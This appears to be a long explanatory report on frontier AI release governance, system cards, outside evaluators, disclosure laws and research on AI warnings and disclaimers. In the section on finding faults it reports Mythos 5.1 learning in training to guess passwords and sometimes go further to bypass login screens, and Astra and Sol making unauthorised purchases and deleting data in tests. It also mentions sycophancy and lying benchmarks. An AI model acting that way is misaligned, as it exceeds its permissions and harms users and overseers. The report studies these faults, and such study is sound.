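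Time magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would still delay development under the new policy if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company in second place could therefore continue despite seeing a serious danger. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, told the magazine he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

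The disagreement depends largely on what a pause by one company would achieve. If competitors would take over its customers and staff, Anthropic's argument is strong. If a public halt by a leading developer would alarm governments or shame others into stopping, the old promise was valuable even if nobody copied it. There is little evidence either way, since no developer has stopped for long. A promise also helps outsiders before anyone has to keep it, because they can tell when a company has broken it, whereas it is much harder to show that a company has misjudged whether a risk is "significant".

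Instead of the fixed promise, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on its models. Outside experts review some of this work. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR also wrote an updated review, which anticipated changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The review evidently improved the argument, but Opus 4.6 had been on sale since early February.

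### How did Anthropic decide on Mythos Preview?

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows how Anthropic makes release decisions under the new policy. A system card is a long document on a model and its safeguards, usually published at release. Anthropic tested several versions of the model during training, including some without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It then compared the results with its latest Risk Report. When a new model is significantly more capable than those in the report, the policy requires Anthropic to explain publicly how the model changes the report's analysis.

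At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can choose a majority of the directors, oversee them. Staff supply the evidence but, like OpenAI's advisory group, don't make the final decision.

Anthropic also set aside 24 hours, for the first time, to test a model's alignment before making an early version widely available inside the company. Some faults appear only after weeks of ordinary work, so a day is short, but it gave the testers a chance to object.

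Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, even though the company concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. According to the system card, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. Anthropic's most important restriction on a model that spring therefore came from its leaders' judgement. This speaks well of them, but different leaders could have released the model under the same rules.

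### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025, defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections. Google sets an early-warning level below each one so that staff can prepare safeguards before a model reaches the critical level. In August 2025, for example, it announced that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached the early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and released it with additional protections.

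Once a model reaches a critical level, Google's staff write a safety case, and the company doesn't make the model generally available until its governance bodies find the argument adequate. The third version of Google's framework extends these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Unlike OpenAI's framework, Google's doesn't name one person who makes the decision, so outsiders have a harder time telling who would be responsible for a mistake. In the February 2025 version, Google also wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, which is a broader exception than OpenAI's clause about rivals' releases.

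Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would give significant help towards a catastrophic outcome, Meta keeps it inside the company until safeguards lower the risk. If the model would uniquely enable such an outcome and Meta can't prevent this, the company stops development. The word "uniquely" means the model is compared with rivals, so one that adds nothing to existing tools doesn't reach this threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its own criteria.

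In August 2025, xAI, the developer of Grok, published a framework with unusually specific limits. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions in a test and lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states to be true. Outsiders can check these limits much more easily than wording such as "sufficiently minimize", although a model that lies in 49% of MASK cases would still meet the limit for lying.

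### Which checks cover everyday faults?

Hallucination, bias and sycophancy mostly fall outside these frameworks. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to repair. A chatbot's wrong advice about a medicine could kill someone, but it would harm people one at a time, and bad medical advice is much older than AI. A bias that keeps thousands of people from getting a job interview doesn't meet these criteria either, since a company can in principle correct it and compensate them.

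The frameworks treat manipulation inconsistently. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked areas in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. Five months later, Google added harmful manipulation to its critical capability levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers manipulation, but the company calls its approach "exploratory" and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

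OpenAI has another check for everyday faults. In May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company promised to block a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality until it had resolved them. It said it would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if ordinary users seemed to like the new model. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests.

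This is a real commitment, but it is loose because OpenAI did not publish a level of hallucination or sycophancy that would stop a launch, and the company itself decides whether a concern is serious enough. The safety overview for Astra lists seven main findings, including resistance to hidden instructions and better protection for users under 18, but none about hallucination, bias or sycophancy.

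Anthropic reports on honesty and sycophancy in its system cards, but its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't set a pass mark for either. Reviews of individual products can partly fill this gap. Microsoft's reviewers, for instance, might refuse or restrict a hiring tool because the model behind it is biased. But they would catch the fault only in that tool, and the same model could remain available for thousands of other uses.

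### Can outside evaluators stop a release?

Since GPT-4, outside organisations have tested OpenAI's models before release. For GPT-5, they examined areas including deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. OpenAI describes their work as a supplement to its own evaluations. These testers mostly had access to the model but not to the company's internal operations. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some evaluators work inside the companies.

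Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a six-person team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent and have expertise in testing, which excludes anyone who holds shares in the company. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and fewer rights to publish. Anthropic says it can't make all of its safety evidence public, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. METR can examine the evidence and publish its own conclusions.

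Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. The first test came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could have helped other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing but must trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

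OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It admitted METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work on agreed questions about model behaviour, safeguards and monitoring. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The arrangement disappointed some researchers, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages on Slack. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation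 with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Restrictions on conversations with employees may matter more than restrictions on documents. An evaluator can't ask to see a worrying test result without knowing it exists, and an employee who disagrees with a launch is the person most likely to mention it. That employee may hesitate if the company has to be told first.

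None of these evaluators can stop a release. The final decision at both companies rests with the chief executive (at Anthropic, jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer) and, above them, the board. The evaluators can, however, publish an unfavourable report, and the threat of one may lead a company to fix a problem or delay the release. That threat is strongest before launch, when a report could still change the decision, but OpenAI has the right to ask for a delay in publication, which could push a report past the launch.

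## How are a model's limitations found and documented?

Outside evaluators examine only a few models in depth, so most people learn about a model's faults from documents that its developer writes. These documents have become much longer since 2019, when Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the first widely used format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted developers to publish one or two pages with every trained model, covering its intended uses, test data and any caveats.

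Mitchell, Wu and colleagues mainly proposed reporting separate results for different groups of people and different conditions. Their example was a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A single accuracy figure would have hidden that fault from a customer whose users were mostly older men.

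A model card describes a model alone, but people usually use a model inside a product with filters, standing instructions and monitoring. OpenAI therefore published system cards for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in 2023. Products built on the same model can differ greatly. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity.

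Microsoft publishes a third kind of document, the application card, for products that may run on other companies' models. In February 2026, it replaced the Transparency Note for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, with an application card.

| Document | Who writes it | What it contains | When the public gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card, as proposed in 2019 | The model's developers | Intended uses, results by group and condition, caveats | With the model |
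| System card | The developer's staff, who include findings from outside testers | Dangerous abilities, safeguards, behaviour, test scores | Usually on release day |
| Application card | The company that sells the product | Features, intended uses, uses to avoid, limitations | While the product is on sale |

Developers gather the evidence in a system card before they decide whether to release a model, but they usually publish the card afterward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that findings from outside evaluators contribute to the launch decision. Customers and independent researchers see those findings only after Anthropic has made that decision, when it is too late to object.

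System cards have also become very long. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 has more than 300 pages. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed a later card in the same series and focused on what was new because he had already read so many. A small company choosing a model for its help desk is unlikely to read documents this long.

### How do testers find the faults?

The simplest method is to give the model a fixed set of questions and count the mistakes. This works for faults that testers already know to look for. To find others, Anthropic has one model investigate another. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these sessions, based on roughly 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. In each session, the investigating model could invent a user, supply imaginary tools, and go back and try a different approach. A judge model then scored the conversation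 for several dozen kinds of behaviour.

The judge was Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of the model under test, so it may have missed faults that the two models share. Anthropic also acknowledges that most sessions were in English, few were very long, and the investigator had to play the part of any other AI agents.

Testers find some faults by reading records of the model's training. While Mythos 5.1 was learning to operate a computer, Anthropic's staff noticed that some practice tasks began at a login screen without providing a password. The training rewarded the model for getting in anyway. Anthropic then recreated the situation in a separate test, and every Claude model it tested guessed passwords in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 did something more serious to get around the obstacle.

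An audit found that around half of the computer-use tasks encouraged such cheating or made it possible. Anthropic removed those tasks from future training, but Mythos 5.1 had already learned from them. The company released the model and described the problem in the card.

Developers can also find limitations by replaying real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary tasks give a better idea of how often a fault occurs than tasks designed to provoke it. OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from its customers', so the result is mainly evidence about risk inside the company.

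Customers find faults too, and developers can turn their complaints into tests for the next model. OpenAI did this to measure hallucination in Astra.

### Hallucination in the Astra system card

OpenAI tested Astra for factual errors on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported an error by an earlier model. It removed identifying details, then measured how often Astra made any factual error and how often it repeated the reported one. These conversations are unusually difficult, so OpenAI warns readers not to treat the results as the rate of hallucination in everyday use.

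OpenAI reports that Astra made "substantially fewer" factual errors than Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat errors that had been reported. The improvement was greatest when the models had little time to reason. The rates appear only in a chart. The entry doesn't list a safeguard against hallucination or include advice for readers, such as turning on web search or checking certain kinds of answer.

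The comparison may also overstate Astra's advantage over Sol. OpenAI chose the conversations because earlier models had failed in them. If Sol was one of those models, the test includes conversations picked because Sol did badly, and almost any new model would look better on them. Astra is probably more accurate, but a fresh set of questions would better show by how much.

OpenAI also gave hallucination rates in its launch announcement, and changed them twice in about a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. The first copies gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. A later copy gave 2% and 9.4%, and OpenAI then restored the original figures. The company told Forlini that scores vary by a few percentage points with the model version and test run, and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate.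 It is unclear whether these figures come from the test in the system card.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card gives barely any details of the company's internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. With fewer questions, the measured error rate is less certain. If a model makes 4 errors on 100 questions, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. With 420 errors on 10,000 questions, the range narrows to between 3.8% and 4.6%. A drop from 4% to 2% could easily be chance on the smaller test but would be a real improvement on the larger one.

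Anthropic instead scores its test of factual questions by weighing right answers against wrong ones. Like Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones than its predecessor. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

A net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, can hide a difference that matters to users. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, another gets 66 right and 27 wrong, and both decline the rest. Their net scores are 40 and 39, but the second model gives 35% more wrong answers.

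Outside rankings have the same problem, since an advertiser or a critic could truthfully cite only the result that suits them. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test on which Fable 5 came first for recalling facts but only 15th on a measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted ignorance.

Developers also use "hallucination" for different faults. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 scored 91.8% on prompts that referred to missing material, such as a file the user never attached. The article calls this similar to OpenAI's results, in which up to 5.8% of answers contained incorrect information with web browsing and 10.9% without it. But a model that admits a file is missing may still get a date wrong, so these figures can't show which company's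 model is more reliable. The OpenAI figures do suggest that turning on browsing removes almost half of the faulty answers.

### What does a useful entry contain?

To act on a known limitation, a reader needs to know when it appears, how often, how bad the results can be, which uses it affects and what to do about it. Few entries cover all of these. The table compares two entries from the Astra card with the part of Microsoft's application card on bias and "ungrounded" content (statements that the source material doesn't support).

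| | Astra: hallucination | Astra: unintended actions at work | Microsoft 365 Copilot: bias and ungrounded content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Conversations in which earlier models had failed | Simulated workplace software, with and without a rule to ask for approval | Not given |
| Frequency | Shown in a chart | 3.0% with the rule, 3.4% without it | Not given |
| Severity | Not given | Separate rates for harms such as unauthorised purchases and deleted data | Not given |
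| Affected uses | Not given | Tasks in which the model operates a computer or browser | Listed separately, including medical and financial uses |
| Advice | None | None, but by default the model asks before some actions | Avoid uses such as diagnosing patients |

The entry on unintended actions shows that OpenAI can describe a limitation in detail when it chooses to. Without the approval rule, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, compared with 38.0% for Sol. With the rule, the rates fell to 4.3% and 7.4%. OpenAI designed these tests to be tricky, but a company that wants an agent to buy office supplies can still learn that the rule helps and that the agent sometimes breaks it.

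Microsoft explains Copilot's bias and ungrounded content by calling AI services "fallible and probabilistic". That description fits every language model and would still fit if Copilot's error rate doubled, so it doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust a meeting summary. For more detail, Microsoft refers readers to a separate note on OpenAI's models and to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describe the underlying models but not how Copilot behaves with a company's own files.

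The application card gives more helpful advice about uses. For example, Microsoft tells customers to avoid using Copilot in ways that could affect someone's access to credit, housing or employment. The developer of a general model can't easily give such advice for thousands of products it will never see, whereas Microsoft knows that people use Copilot to write emails and summarise meetings.

A better entry can be short. For example, a nurse could act on this entry for an AI medical assistant, which uses invented figures: "Without web search, 3 in 100 answers about drug doses contained an error that could cause harm. With search, 1 in 100 did. Errors were most common for children's doses. Check every dose against an official reference."

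### What does the law require?

Developers wrote the early cards voluntarily. The European Union and California now require some documentation, and New York soon will.

| Rules | When they apply | What a developer must document | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the transparency chapter of its Code of Practice | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Design, training, data, energy use and permitted uses | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
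| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Intended uses, restrictions and supported languages, plus catastrophic risks for the largest developers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Safety practices and severe risks, largely as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

In the EU, the AI Act sets the binding duties. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the transparency chapter, a developer fills in a standard form for each model and keeps it up to date. The Commission's AI Office can ask to see the form. Companies that build products on the model can ask for the parts meant for them, which the developer must normally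 provide within 14 days. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance with the Act.

The developer doesn't have to publish this form, but it does have to publish a summary of its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, for example, describes how the company's web crawler collects pages and how website owners can block it. This is useful to a newspaper worried about copyright, but the summary doesn't include how often Astra invents quotations.

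SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time they release such a model, they must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets but must explain why. California's attorney general enforces the law.

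Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and New York then amended it to follow California's law more closely. One difference is the deadline for reporting serious safety incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and usually 15 days in California.

These laws don't require developers to disclose most everyday faults. In California, a developer must list the languages its model supports and the model's intended uses, but it doesn't have to report how much worse the model performs in some of those languages or how often the model hallucinates, flatters users or treats job applicants unfairly.

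The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering such faults. It requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". But the Code's form has no field for a hallucination rate, so a developer can complete it without measuring one.

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to come with instructions that state the system's accuracy. This requirement was due to begin in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone it to December 2027.

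There is a reasonable case for concentrating on catastrophic risks. Customers can discover for themselves that a chatbot gets dates wrong and switch to another, but they can't find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The case for giving bias less attention is weaker, because a rejected job applicant sees only one decision and usually can't tell that the software treats a whole group unfairly.

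### How complete is disclosure?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on how much they publish. For the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each of 13 companies and gave one point for each item the company disclosed. The questions cover how a company builds its model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. The researchers worked from reports the companies submitted, or from public documents where a company submitted none.

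The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14 each. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. The 2024 average was 58, but the researchers have since changed many of the questions and added companies that scored poorly, so the drop may overstate any decline in transparency.

The index measures openness on many topics, including training data, labour and energy use, so a company can score high without describing its model's faults well. Companies also get points for disclosing a fact whether or not it is reassuring. IBM's score of 95 is therefore not evidence that its models hallucinate less than OpenAI's.

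A card can also report many numbers but omit the one that would explain the release decision. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, teams of experts used the model on biological research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed but objected that readers can't tell what result would have crossed the threshold. They can check whether the model has improved, but they can't judge how close Anthropic came to a different decision.

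### Why do some models arrive without a card?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, a Google product director, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that the company would publish a card when it made the model generally available. She said Google had already carried out safety tests. Google published a short card in mid-April. Critics said it had too little detail, partly because it didn't mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

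Doshi's explanation is unconvincing because Google did not limit the model to a few testers. It opened the model to paying subscribers on the first day and to all users of its Gemini app within a week. The label "experimental" did not reduce the number of people who could encounter a fault. If Google had completed its tests before the release, it could at least have published the main results with the model.

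OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch this was because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". That reason makes sense for catastrophic risks if OpenAI had already tested a stronger model, but less so for everyday faults such as hallucination, which may be more common in a less capable model.

It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2, counts as a separate model. The introduction to OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) names the Instant and Thinking versions but not Pro, which went on sale the same day. This may be because OpenAI doesn't consider Pro a separate model. Its earlier card for GPT-5 described that generation's Pro version as the Thinking model with a setting that uses extra computing power to work on a problem in parallel.

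If GPT-5.2 Pro works in the same way, results for Thinking are a reasonable guide to its tone and refusals, but a weaker guide to its dangerous abilities, since customers pay for Pro because it solves harder problems. OpenAI's own framework calls for testing at the strongest settings. OpenAI could have resolved the question by publishing a few results for Pro or a sentence explaining why Thinking's results were sufficient.

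California's SB 53 has since made it harder to publish late. A developer of a large enough model must publish its transparency report by the time it releases the model or a substantially modified version. The law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but a company could hardly claim that exemption for a preview open to millions of people. A company could still argue that a Pro version isn't a substantial modification.

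A card published on time can still contain errors. On 22 September 2026, almost three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the test incorrectly. It recorded the correction in a dated list of changes at the top of the card. This is good practice, but a hospital that had chosen Astra in the first week would have relied on the wrong scores.

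### How did Anthropic revise the Claude Fable 5 card?

In June 2026, a system card led to a change in the product it described. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a safeguard against requests that could speed up the development of competing frontier models, such as requests for help designing AI chips or systems for training across many computers. According to the original card, the safeguard would act without notifying the user.

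According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company introduced the safeguard because it worried about helping other developers build equally powerful models without equally strong protections, although it was uncertain how serious this risk was. Secrecy makes the safeguard harder to evade, because a rival who received a notice would know exactly which requests trigger it and could rephrase them more easily.

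Users objected to the lack of notice. A researcher who received a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the safeguard had interfered, and might waste days looking for an error in their own work. Anthropic expected the safeguard not to affect the vast majority of AI research, but without a notice, researchers had no way to report cases where it went wrong.

Anthropic changed the safeguard and published a revised card on 11 June. When the new safeguard detects such a request in Claude's apps, it passes the request to an Opus model and shows the user which model answered. Fable's safeguards for biology and cybersecurity already worked this way.

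The revised card begins with a list of changes, where Anthropic notes that it replaced the description of the safeguard and removed a footnote that no longer applied. It kept part of the discussion of the first version in the chapter on the model's welfare. Readers can therefore see that the company changed its mind, but they need a copy of the original to compare the two descriptions in full.

The objections were possible only because Anthropic had disclosed the hidden safeguard. Users who hadn't read the card were unlikely to notice it. The company responded in just two days, which suggests it could have made the same change before launch if it had shown the description to a few outside researchers.

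## Do published limitations change how people use a model?

Most people learn about a chatbot's faults from a fixed notice on the screen or a warning in the answer, rather than from a model or system card. Researchers have run many experiments on notices and warnings but know much less about who reads the cards.

### Who reads the cards?

Much of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models and displays each model's card on its page. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 of these cards. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found that adding them was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. That should reassure developers who fear that documentation will drive users away. But download counts don't show whether anyone read the section on limitations or used the model more carefully.

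Hugging Face actively promotes cards. On GitHub, where programmers share code, *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found only 24.

*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) reports hour-long individual interviews with analysts, some of whom rarely or never wrote code. The researchers asked what documentation the analysts used and had them explore a card on screen. Such interviews can show whether people understand a card, but not whether the analysts would have opened it at work, because the researchers paid them $125 to take part.

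The known readers of system cards are mostly journalists, researchers and specialist reviewers. They can help other users indirectly, as when complaints led Anthropic to change Fable 5's hidden safeguard. There is little research on whether companies that buy a model act on its system card. A buyer might reject the model, restrict it to certain tasks or have staff check its answers, and download counts wouldn't show any of these choices.

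### Do fixed notices work?

ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested this notice in a randomized trial with 186 medical students, reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. Each student diagnosed three fictional patients and then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other possible diagnosis was correct. Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

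The students gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier experiments of this kind, so the notice had little room to make them more sceptical. The researchers also made every case ambiguous, so the trial measured willingness to change a diagnosis rather than ability to catch an error. The margin of error includes a halving of the odds of changing a diagnosis, so the notice could still have a useful effect.

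In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had more success with a reminder to verify the model's advice. They recruited 400 people online to answer two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the researchers made the advice wrong about half the time. The table shows how often people followed the advice when it contradicted their first answer.

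| Form of the advice on the logic questions | Followed wrong advice | Followed correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 66% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 44% | 71% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 37% | 58% |

With plain advice, people followed correct advice only 1.17 times as often as wrong advice. The reminder raised this ratio to 1.62 and was the only one of the three changes to improve it significantly. But it did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars, and final scores on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups.

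Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed this field in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they describe, researchers made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false claims.

### Are medical disclaimers disappearing?

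In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. For medical images, it fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models.

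These figures probably exaggerate the decline. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but 0.3% of those about medicines. The 2025 average for images looks too low, since Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. A simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

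Sharma and colleagues also did not count advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) counted this advice in 908 answers that four models gave to 227 real patients' questions in July 2025. Of these answers, 97% recommended consulting a professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse. This advice is more useful than "I am not a doctor" because it gives the patient something to do.

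But three of the four models told patients to see a professional, without conditions, in almost nine out of ten answers, even though Reis and colleagues judged that about a third of the patients could start with self-care or wait. The models did use more urgent wording for more serious cases, which may be the only useful signal left when nearly everyone gets the same recommendation.

Other researchers have found disclaimers far more often than Sharma and colleagues did. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, 82.8% of text answers had a disclaimer, but only 28% of answers about images did. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, 60% to 97% of answers about hip X-rays had one, depending on the model. How researchers phrase their questions may therefore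 matter as much as a model's age.

O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* quotes MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who suggested that companies may be dropping disclaimers to win trust and increase use. That motive is plausible, but Sharma and colleagues could not see which design changes caused the decline. If general disclaimers barely affect what people do, losing them also matters less than it would appear from the figures.

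### What happens when a model voices doubt?

Individual answers from a model can also include expressions of doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For one group, half of the search engine's answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". The researchers placed these phrases at random, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong.

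People in this group agreed with the system 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no expressions of doubt. Their accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 63.9% for those who saw none. They also reported searching the internet more often when an answer expressed doubt. An impersonal version, "There is uncertainty, but it seems", had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

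People without the AI system got 74.2% right. The expressions of doubt therefore undid most of the damage from the system's bad advice but did not make the system useful. They would probably help less with a model that is wrong less often.

The wording a model uses to express confidence can greatly affect whether people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people chose between using a model's answer to a trivia question and looking up the answer. They relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's". Such phrases help only if they match how likely the answer is to be correct, and according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research, models tend to express too much confidence.

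Two experiments from 2026 had less encouraging results. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. People rated answers marked high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and those marked low confidence 3.62. They rated correct answers only slightly higher than wrong ones (3.78 against 3.63), although the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. The study measured opinions, so it can't show how many people would have checked the dose before taking the drug.

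Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

More detail about a model's uncertainty doesn't necessarily help users. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. The researchers showed uncertainty for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning, each word, or not at all. Scores for each word made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because they assumed the unmarked words were reliable. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the internet or open the links provided. None of the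 three displays reliably improved participants' accuracy.

### Ignored warnings and misplaced distrust

People stop noticing a warning that they see often. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people's response to computer security warnings weakened at the second showing and with each one after. The effect can spread, since people who recognised a warning from a trusted website were less likely to read a similar one elsewhere. Attention recovers if people stop seeing the warning for a while, which can't happen when a notice is always on the screen.

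The chatbot experiments were too short to measure this effect. Participants saw one answer in Warren and colleagues' experiment, four in Bo and colleagues' and eight in Kim and colleagues'. A regular user may see the same notice hundreds of times a year. Bo and colleagues caution that the benefit of their reminder may not last, and suggest showing warnings only when errors are especially likely.

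A warning that people do notice can make them reject correct answers too. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy on questions the system had answered correctly fell from 94.8% to 83.1% when the impersonal phrase appeared. Highlighting had a similar effect in Bo and colleagues' experiment. People followed correct advice less often on the logic questions, though that drop could be due to chance, and significantly fewer people fully accepted good advice on the jar task.

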